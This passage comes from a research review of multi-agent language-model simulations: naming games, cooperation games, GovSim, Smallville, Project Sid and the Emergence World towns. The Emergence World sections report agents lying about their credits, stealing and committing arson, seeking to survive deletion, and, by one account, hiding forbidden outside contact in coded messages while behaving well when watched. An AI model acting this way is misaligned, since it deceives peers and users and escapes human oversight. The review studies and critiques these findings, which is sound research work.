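| Round | Pair | Choices | Points each | Most likely next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Q and M | −50 | A switches to M (95%), B switches to Q (over 99%) |
| 1 | C and D | M and M | +100 | Both keep M (99%) |
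| 2 | A and C | M and M | +100 | Both keep M (over 99%) |
| 2 | B and D | Q and M | −50 | B switches to M (85%), D switches to Q (84%) |

The agents nearly always keep a letter that worked and copy their partner after a failure. If they did only this, the population would never agree, because two mismatched agents would swap letters and the number using Q would stay the same. Agreement has to come from the exceptions. Agents that failed with M and then with Q return to M 85 per cent of the time, while agents that failed with Q and then with M return to Q only 45 per cent of the time, so M spreads.

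In the main experiments, populations of 24 agents chose from ten letters. Populations of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter, and all except Llama 2 did so by about the fifteenth population round. Each agent plays once or twice per population round on average. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from the whole alphabet.

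### A bias that single agents do not show

Every letter is worth the same number of points, so if individual agents have no preference, each letter should win about equally often. In the two-letter game, agents with no memory chose Q and M almost equally often, but the populations clearly favoured M.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added a "committed minority" of agents that always chose the other.

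| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Minority needed to overturn M | Minority needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The bias is clear in the Llama models but doubtful in Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. In earlier laboratory experiments with people, a minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention. The models' thresholds vary far more, but comparisons between the models are rough because Llama 3 played in a larger population with a shorter memory, and its thresholds come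 from only three runs per experiment.

Flint's group-size study extends this work to populations too large to run directly. The researchers recorded a model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the population grew. Chance events early in a run mostly decide the outcome in small groups but average out in large ones. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

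*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined opinions instead of names in groups of 20 to 500 agents, using models that included GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed level or rose slightly, and the agents' built-in bias tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as easily drawn into a shared position as the groups of 50 in the main experiments.

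### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

Researchers have published many studies of naming games, which are probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that this makes the results impossible to interpret. "Data leakage" means that the training data already contained the findings. Agents that work out a convention would leave the same record as agents that reproduce what players in such studies usually do.

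Barrie and Törnberg tested whether fourteen models recognised the game by showing each one the rules ten times. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

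This is good evidence that the models know the game, but it doesn't show that they use this knowledge when they play, as Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They also asked several models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. The models' prediction of convergence was therefore about two players, and advice that works for two players can fail in a larger population. If every pair kept using its first successful letter, different pairs would use different letters and the population would stay divided.

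The bias is harder still to explain as recall. Llama 3.1 would not have learned to favour M over Q from a published study, and the preferred name differs between models. If the models were recalling published results, we would also expect tipping points near 25 per cent, but they ranged from zero to 67 per cent. The bias must still come from training in a broad sense, since the trained weights produce the choice probabilities, but a learned tendency that appears only after several games is different from a remembered research finding.

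Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code makes agreement trivial, because it contains a rule that narrows agents' options to a name that has just succeeded. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that it treats all names alike, so it can't explain why one name keeps winning. Their answer is convincing about the bias towards one name but less so about agreement itself, because a rule that favours successful names does make agreement more likely.

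Two checks narrow the possible explanations but do not settle the dispute. The original study replaced the letters with random strings and still found biased agreement. This rules out familiarity with particular letters, but a model can still recognise the structure of the game. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. It also developed a bias, so instruction tuning is not the cause.

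Barrie and Törnberg propose inventing a game that could not be in any model's training data, though researchers would then have no human results to compare with. They also say that strict control over the training data would solve the problem. The cleanest test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the literature on coordination games and one without it, and run a population of agents on each. If both populations agreed equally quickly, then agents would not need to recall the literature to reach agreement. Barrie and Törnberg would be largely right if the only population to agree was the one whose model was trained on the literature.

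The naming game is a relatively favourable case because the literature contains no answer about which name should win. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal trials of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most models gave explanations that attributed their choices to existing research. Cooperation games are open to the same influence, since textbooks describe both the selfish solution and people's tendency to depart from it.

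### Cooperation over generations

In the donor game that Vallinder and Hughes studied, twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program pairs them up and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. If a donor with 10 units gives 5 to a recipient with 10, the donor ends up with 5 and the recipient with 20. The pair's total rises from 20 to 25, although the donor loses 5 units.

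Agents alternate between giving and receiving for twelve rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor. Giving benefits the donor only if a reputation for generosity brings gifts from other agents. Before deciding, a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what the agent it gave to had itself given before that, and so on for up to three steps. This lets the donor distinguish an agent that gave little to a generous partner from one that was punishing an ungenerous partner. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

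The six agents with the most resources then survive, and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then writes its own modified strategy. This process runs for ten generations. The agents are told that their goal is to finish with as many units as possible and that the best half will survive, but they are not told to be generous.

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. In the best run of each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened by donating 62 per cent and then followed a weighted formula. Its strategy included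 a bonus for the last rounds of the game, which could never apply because agents do not know how many rounds there are.

Two of the five Claude populations failed to develop cooperation. Their first generations donated 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population's initial donations need to be above some threshold for cooperation to develop, but five runs are too few to establish one.

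It is also unclear how much of the change is due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A Claude population could therefore become more generous just because Claude tends to raise donations. Vallinder and Hughes suggest separating the two effects by placing new agents among a fixed set of others.

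In another version, donors could give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude populations did somewhat better with this option, although their agents used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. These results cover three models from 2024 and do not support a general ranking of the companies that made them.

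### The shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource that can run out. In the fishing version, a lake holds 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. A run lasts at most twelve months.

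If every agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80. A second month at that rate leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. The lake then holds less than the agents' combined catch of 60 tons, so an extra 2 tons per agent each month is enough to empty it in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and two other versions with the same mathematics, one about grazing sheep and one about factory pollution. Most models exhausted the resource within the first two months. GPT-4o did best, lasting all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more. Adding a selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents cut the share of complete runs to 33 per cent.

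#### "What if everybody did that?"

Philosophers call this question universalisation, and it is a familiar test of whether an action is right. Piatti and colleagues based an intervention on it, which extended survival by an average of four months. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the simulation filled in the correct amount. They did not ask the agents the question itself.

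The sentence therefore combines a moral idea with the answer to a calculation. Many models were bad at that calculation, and those that were better at it kept the resource going for longer, so the improvement may come largely from knowing the limit. A fairer test of universalisation would use two separate prompts, one that asks the question without giving the limit and one that gives the limit without mentioning everyone else.

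In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per model and added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They also wrote a version in which housemates must remove rubbish before it makes their home unliveable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishing scenario.

| Model | Lake: average months survived | Lake with the added sentence | Rubbish |
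|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The sentence clearly has the same effect again. GPT-4o-mini's catches also fit the simpler explanation. Without the sentence, each agent took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. With it, each averaged 10 tons a month for the whole year, exactly the sustainable limit.

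The rubbish version suggests that cooperation is not a fixed property of a model. Llama 2 13B failed in the lake version even with help, yet it managed the rubbish for twelve months. Agents in the rubbish version discussed taking turns, which they never did in the lake version. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from human writing about household chores. If so, the story around a game can affect the outcome more than its payoffs do, and the training data affects the outcome even when no agent recalls a particular study.

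Groups that mixed models also behaved differently from groups of one model. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. All three of these groups survived the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one group in three survived. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish stock collapsed before the others could persuade them to fish less. Even with only one GPT-4o-mini agent, groups whose other four members were GPT-4-turbo agents lasted less than four months on average.

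*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim to study self-government, in which agents can change the institutions that manage the resource.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in a public goods game. Four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them into a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so keeping them always leaves the individual with more. But if everyone contributes, everyone doubles their points.

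| Ordinary model | Contributed, out of 100 trials | Reasoning version | Contributed, out of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with fifteen steps. This is better evidence that reasoning matters, but GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to ensure its self-interest. The fall may partly reflect the content of the steps, not just their number.

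Standard economic theory recommends keeping the points in a single game, so doing so isn't necessarily a mistake. The losses are clearer over ten rounds, where groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and the GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less.

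Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar but less uniform pattern. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for fifteen rounds. They could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another, or a group without such sanctions. Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting increased, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Yet its average payoff was lowest at the high setting, where it also punished most relative to rewarding. Contributions are therefore an incomplete measure of successful cooperation.

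These findings differ from those of GovSim, where the more capable models cooperated best, because the games reward different things. In GovSim, an agent that empties the lake loses its own future catch, so better planning helps even a selfish agent to hold back. A selfish agent in a single public goods game does best by keeping its points, and better planning makes it more likely to do so.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed when it reasoned at length, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, so the results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. The effect probably depends on what developers reward when they train a model to reason. All the reasoning models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so their contribution rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

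## What appears when language-model agents share a simulated world for days or weeks?

A simulated town allows far more kinds of behaviour than the donor game, in which an agent can decide only how much to give. Agents in the town can also walk away, spread a rumour, propose a law or burn down the library, and the fire may still affect their neighbours a week later. However, it is harder to tell what caused any particular behaviour in the town.

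Memory and distance both affect what appears in a shared world. The 100 agents in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) live in a copy of Lakeside in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 places to visit. An agent perceives only what lies within 80 metres, so it learns of an event only by being nearby or hearing about it from another agent. The researchers also ran a version without persistent memory, the most direct way to test what memory contributes.

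Scarcity gives agents a reason to make deals with one another. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents running on GPT and DeepSeek models were given no economic strategy, but they began to make loans, transfer resources and trade votes for access once the researchers introduced verified work and limited access. When the agents could elect one agent to allocate access, economic differences grew, but long exclusions became less common.

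### Smallville and the party invitation

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built the best-known early world of this kind and described it in *Generative Agents*. Their town, Smallville, had 25 agents, each of which began with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships. The agents ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which could read only a limited amount of text at a time, so the program had to choose which past events to show it. It did this in a loop with three parts:

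1. *Memory.* The program stores everything an agent observes as dated sentences. It then retrieves the sentences with the highest combined score for recency, importance and relevance. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, and relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation.
2. *Reflection.* When the importance of recent events adds up to a set total, usually two or three times a day, the model draws broader conclusions from them, for example that a neighbour is devoted to his research. These conclusions go into memory too.
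3. *Planning.* The model drafts the day in outline, then breaks it into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. If something unexpected happens, it decides whether to change the plan.

The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news spread to twelve other agents, and the researchers confirmed each case by finding the conversation in which the agent had heard it. Isabella invited twelve agents, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy and four had shown interest but never planned to go.

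The party was the researchers' idea, so only the spread of invitations and the attendance were emergent. Both relied on the memory system, because an agent has to remember an invitation to pass it on or act on it. Park and colleagues tested that system by removing parts of it and asking 100 people to rank the agents' interview answers by believability. The full version ranked highest, which is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning make agents more convincing.

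### Project Sid

A year later, the company Altera put much larger groups, some with more than 1,000 agents, into the video game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (2024) claims that these agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed shared rules, and spread a religion.

| Claim | Setup | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised roles | 30 agents in a village, all with the same general mission | A language model named each agent's role from its recent goals |
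| Shared rules | 25 taxpayers, three influencers and an election manager, with a law requiring a fifth of each taxpayer's goods | The share of goods that taxpayers put into a common chest before and after a vote on the law |
| Religion | 500 agents, including 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion | The number of agents that used words such as "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" |

The evidence that agents took on roles is fairly good. Their actions tended to match their role labels, and roles were less varied and less stable when Altera removed the agents' ability to track what others thought and wanted.

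The tax result comes from counting goods in a chest, which needs no interpretation. Agents paid close to the required fifth, and paid less after influencers who opposed the tax helped change the law. But Altera wrote the tax, the voting procedure and the influencers' opinions, so the agents mainly showed that they could follow rules and respond to persuasion.

The claim about religion is the weakest. Altera told the priests to convert others, and a word count can't distinguish a believer from an agent that mentions the Spaghetti Monster to make fun of it.

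### How Emergence World works

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues argue in *Emergence World* (2026) that these earlier runs were too short. Smallville covered at most a week of simulated time, and Project Sid ran for four hours of real time. Emergence AI, which builds agent software for businesses, ran simulated towns for 15 days each. These towns exist only in software, whereas agents in the AI Village work on real computers. The towns' agents do, however, receive live news and New York's weather.

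Each town has ten agents and more than 40 locations. The agents' names and roles are the same in every town. Kade is a risk researcher, for example, and Flora is a resource strategist. Each agent has a dated record of events, a diary, and labels for its relationships, such as "rival" or "best friend". It can use more than 120 tools, but many work only in certain places. Agents file complaints at the police station and vote at the town hall.

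An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the local currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. The agents can also vote to remove another agent. Proposals need 70 per cent approval and can amend the constitution, move credits or create new agents.

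Four of the towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth mixed the four models. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup "several times", without giving a number, and report one run of each that they consider representative, so every count below comes from a single run. They say the broad outcome stayed the same across runs but the figures varied.

### What happened in the five worlds

The crime totals in this table come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, and most of the other figures come from the paper. A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson.

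| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all died within about 4 days) | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within 7 days) | No votes | 0 |
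| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Many votes, with much more disagreement than in the Claude world | 15 |

The crime totals are misleading because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's committed 183 in about four days, or roughly 46 a day in both worlds. Yet all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died, so the crime rate does not explain why the Grok world collapsed.

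Punches cannot kill in this simulation, but theft could kill indirectly, because a thief takes all the victim's credits, up to ten. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* breaks the Grok total down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* gives 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons for the Gemini world, which leaves 65 thefts from that world's total. Theft was thus about four times as frequent per day among the Grok agents. But the thief can still use the stolen credits, and one Grok agent held about 15 credits while telling the others that it was dying, yet never recharged. Some Grok agents may have neglected to stay alive, as the GPT-5-mini agents did.

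Akkil and colleagues call the Claude world's government deliberative, although its approval rate was 98 per cent and anything above 85 per cent counts as a rubber stamp on their own scale. The voting rules probably contributed to the high rate. A proposal's author counted as a supporter, and the proposal passed automatically once six more agents backed it. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting seems to have ended at about the sixth vote, often before agents who disagreed had voted. The founding constitution also made voting compulsory, which would have raised participation.

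#### Lies about money

The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they lied. Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flagged possible deception, and the researchers checked each flag against the credit ledger and other records. In the Claude world, they confirmed 18 messages in which an agent asked for credits and claimed to have none while it still had some to spend. There were seven such confirmed messages in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world.

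This is strong evidence that Claude agents deceived one another, but only weak evidence that they did so more than other agents. A lie sent to five agents counts five times, and all 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Grok agents also had far less time to lie.

Only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed world held up when checked, partly because the classifier had marked truthful accusations of theft as lies. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades across all five worlds, and in one of those the recipient returned the money.

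### The mixed world, Mira and Flora

Press accounts disagree about which models ran agents in the mixed world. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, counts three models, but the company's paper lists all four. Claude ran Kade and Lovely, GPT-5-mini ran Horizon and Spark, Grok ran Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, and Gemini ran Anchor, Flora and Mira.

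Mira and Flora, who became famous as a couple that set fire to buildings, both ran on Gemini but lived in the mixed world. The Romanian article *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* places them in the Gemini world, an understandable mistake because every world had its own Mira and Flora.

Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to Verdict, the company called this the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself. The diary is weak evidence of a motive, because agents are prompted to keep a journal and record "existential truths" about themselves, which encourages a model trained on human writing to use dramatic language.

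The crime figures for the mixed world are also inconsistent. Emergence AI's announcement gives a total of 352, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper lists 28 arsons for Flora in one place and 56 in another. Neither publication explains these differences. The mixed world ranks between Gemini and Grok on either total, but the figures for individual agents are best treated as approximate.

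#### Do agents pick up one another's norms?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and they call the resulting changes in behaviour "normative drift". As evidence, they cite the share of each model's actions that broke the rules.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
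| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The company emphasised Claude's agents, which were peaceful in their own world but broke the rules when they shared a world with other models' agents. The rule-breaking consisted of three actions out of 8,168, all by one Claude agent, Kade, in a single episode. Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, and Kade responded by threatening Flora and then stealing from it. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so the comparison can't show whether Kade had learned a bad norm or was retaliating. A better test would place a Claude agent among agents that commit arson but don't target it.

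Grok's rate fell much more. Akkil and colleagues attribute this fall to a surrounding majority that rarely broke the rules, yet elsewhere they write that the Claude pair lived among a majority that often did. Their counts support the first description, because Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. Norms may not be needed to explain the fall, though. In the Grok world, violence led to repeated retaliation, and three Grok agents among calmer neighbours would have had fewer opponents willing to keep fighting.

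The underlying model does not fully explain which agents broke the rules. Among the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, the rule-breaking rate was 7.8 per cent for Flora, 3.1 per cent for Mira and 0.6 per cent for Anchor.

Crime in the mixed world eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some restraint. But seven of the ten agents died, and two agents had committed 91 per cent of the violations, so the deaths are a simpler explanation.

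### What the prompts already suggested

Many of the most striking events followed hints in the instructions. Every agent needs "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to get it, but also states that violence is criminal. The arson tool's description reserves it for a character driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". Romance between agents is not very surprising either, since the prompt also urges them to hug, kiss and flirt.

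The agents' assigned roles also encouraged this behaviour. Anchor's description calls complacency the enemy and recommends physical confrontation. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back with a remark about punching the complacency out. In the Claude world, Flora's role called for taxes and for an economy in which doing nothing is expensive, and on the first day Flora proposed a tax on inaction.

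According to the announcement, the rules also banned deception and hoarding resources. The prompts and founding constitution that Akkil and colleagues print explicitly ban violence, theft and arson, but not deception or hoarding. An agent that lied about its credits was therefore not clearly breaking a rule it had read.

These hints cannot explain the differences between worlds, because every world had the same ones. The Claude agents read the same invitation to punch their neighbours but never did. The hints do explain why the crimes took the forms they did, so a punch in this town is a poor example of emergent behaviour.

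A better example comes from the mixed world, where the agents approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing. They adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer explaining how its arrival would make the group more resilient. No instruction mentioned Lux, and the preparations only make sense if the agents were relying on one another's texts.

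Some behaviour falls between these cases. Lovely, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, published an analysis of 2,110 tool calls with four predictions to be scored later, and it laid bricks for a monument to dead agents. Its role was to preserve the town's history and create rituals, and the prompt praises scientific discovery. The role made some kind of memorial likely, but the agent itself chose a five-column monument.

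### Emergence World 2

Emergence AI published a second experiment in September 2026. Barkley (2026) reported seven worlds in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, but The Insider, whose journalists read the full report, reported eight in *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*. Seven ran on one model each, and the eighth ran on a mix of models. Each world began with ten agents, and most ran for 16 days.

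Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 replaced their earlier versions, and the researchers added two Chinese models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max, and a European one, Mistral Medium 3.5. The towns also had a more developed economy. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes a central bank, a reputation system and a market for attention, and reports more than 850,000 model calls in total.

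#### The planned shocks

This time the researchers deliberately disrupted the towns with phishing attacks and false information. 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* describes a phishing test in which malicious instructions misled ten agents. The agents leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents, and the simulated central bank eventually burned down. In another scenario, agents accepted false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" one of their own. When agents believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

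A planned shock, such as a phishing attack, is a better design than waiting for a problem to arise, because the researchers know when it began and what the agents received. They can then trace how one compromised agent affects the next. To measure the effect of the attack, they would also need to run the same world without it. The published accounts do not describe such a comparison, so they show that these populations were vulnerable but not how much of the later damage the phishing caused.

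Agents also became more active by day and more reflective at night. The setup could easily explain this, because the first experiment's prompt included the time of day at every turn, and a model given the word "night" is likely to write about quiet reflection.

#### The "secret language"

The finding that attracted the most attention was that agents became hard to understand. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the share of opaque messages approaches 55 per cent for Gemini and 50 per cent for GPT, exceeds 40 per cent for Claude, and mostly stays below 5 per cent for Qwen and Mistral. The Insider gives lower figures of 40 per cent for Gemini, 35 per cent for GPT and 30 per cent for Claude. La Nación's figures may be early peaks and The Insider's may be averages.

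Other language models, not people, made these judgements. They were instructed to decide whether a technically trained observer could work out a message's general meaning, so the percentages depend on how well a model predicts what a person would understand.

Many of the phrases make sense with a little context. Agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in the result. When a Claude agent said a paper "ate three cold hands," it apparently meant that three independent reviewers had examined it. Mistral's agents repeated "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times as a reminder that the record would affect an agent's reputation.

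SmarterArticles argues that the agents' phrases are compression, not a cipher, since a reader can recover the parts of each one. It adds that agents with trust scores to protect have good reason to invent words for trust. The linguist Tony Thorne of King's College London takes a similar view in РБК-Україна's *Втрата контролю над алгоритмами*, comparing the phrases to business jargon, which strengthens a group's identity and excludes outsiders. Niall Curry of the University of Liverpool was more concerned about monitoring, because people who cannot follow agents' exchanges cannot be sure what the agents have done.

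These views are compatible, since agents can develop jargon without meaning to hide anything, and an observer who arrives in the second week can still find it impossible to understand. A glossary that researchers update every day might solve much of the problem, but nobody appears to have tried one here.

Satya Nitta, Emergence AI's co-founder, told La Nación that Claude's agents wanted to contact the world outside the simulation, which the researchers had forbidden. He said the agents stopped using the word "contact", continued in coded messages, and behaved well when they noticed that someone was watching. If the messages support his account, they are much stronger evidence of deliberate concealment than the agents' jargon, which the researchers do not treat as proof of intent. But the company had not released the full transcripts when SmarterArticles examined the study, so outsiders could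 not check the account.

#### What changed between the experiments

Nitta concluded that the most obvious misbehaviour had disappeared in more capable models and that subtler misbehaviour had replaced it. The two experiments cannot establish this, because the company also changed the economy and added planned shocks, and any of these changes could have affected what the agents did. A population under attack also has more occasions for deceit. Running the older models in the new towns would separate the effect of the models from the effects of the other changes.

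The Grok world died out on about the fourth day in both experiments, although the model had changed from Grok 4.1 Fast to Grok 4.3. This suggests a persistent weakness in how Grok models handle this kind of town, but the two collapses do not show what that weakness is.

### What the comparison between models permits

Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), had a headline that called Claude the safest, but Akkil and colleagues explicitly decline to rank the models. They chose cheaper versions such as Flash and mini because the runs were long. A company's best model might behave differently.

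The four single-model worlds had the same roles, tools and starting conditions, and the researchers intended the model to be the only difference. If the outcomes really were consistent across repeated runs, the choice of model strongly affects what happens, at least in this town with these prompts. The result does not show which feature of a model is responsible. The differences could come, for example, from using a non-reasoning version of Grok or from running each model with its provider's default settings.

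How the worlds rank also depends on the measure. Claude's world did best on crime and survival but had the most confirmed lies, and the agents in the mixed world explored more of the town than those in any other world, despite losing seven of their number. The ten agents in a world influence one another, so ten peaceful Claude agents are closer to one observation than to ten.

Akkil and colleagues gave each of the five worlds a different label, so their data don't support their claim that the worlds cluster around a few distinct outcomes. By their written definitions, both the GPT-5-mini world and the mixed world should count as collapses, since fewer than half of the agents in each survived.

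In the second experiment, Qwen and DeepSeek agents used the bank more heavily and saved more cautiously than the others, both in their own worlds and in the mixed one. A habit that persists among different neighbours is better evidence of a model's own tendency than a difference between two separate towns.

### The case for formally verified safeguards

Nitta drew a much stronger conclusion from the first experiment than the paper's results support, telling Verdict that no amount of model-level guardrails could keep such systems predictable over time. Emergence AI promotes "neuroformal" AI as the answer, in which an agent must prove mathematically that an action is safe before carrying it out.

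Emergence AI has a commercial interest in this answer. Its list of press coverage, *Emergence coverage*, includes an article on its plan to sell neuroformal AI to chip designers and several on its results in verified code generation. In its announcement of the first experiment, the company states that it makes no causal claims about the models, and ends by calling for formally verified safety architectures.

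Part of Akkil and colleagues' argument does not depend on the simulation. They cite a proof that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out. On this view, training can make arson rare, but only the software around the model can rule it out, for example by rejecting every arson command.

The fires in Emergence World add little to this, because the researchers deliberately supplied a working arson tool. An ordinary permission check would have stopped the fires without a mathematical proof. Proofs would be more useful for complicated actions, where a simple check might miss a harmful consequence, but someone would first have to define harm precisely enough to prove its absence. Harm is fairly easy to define for setting fire to a building, but much harder for the Claude agents' appeals for credits, which used the same messaging tools as honest requests. Software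 could check a claim about a balance against the ledger, but it has no such record for most of what agents tell one another.

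## How can emergent behaviour be told from an artefact of the setup?

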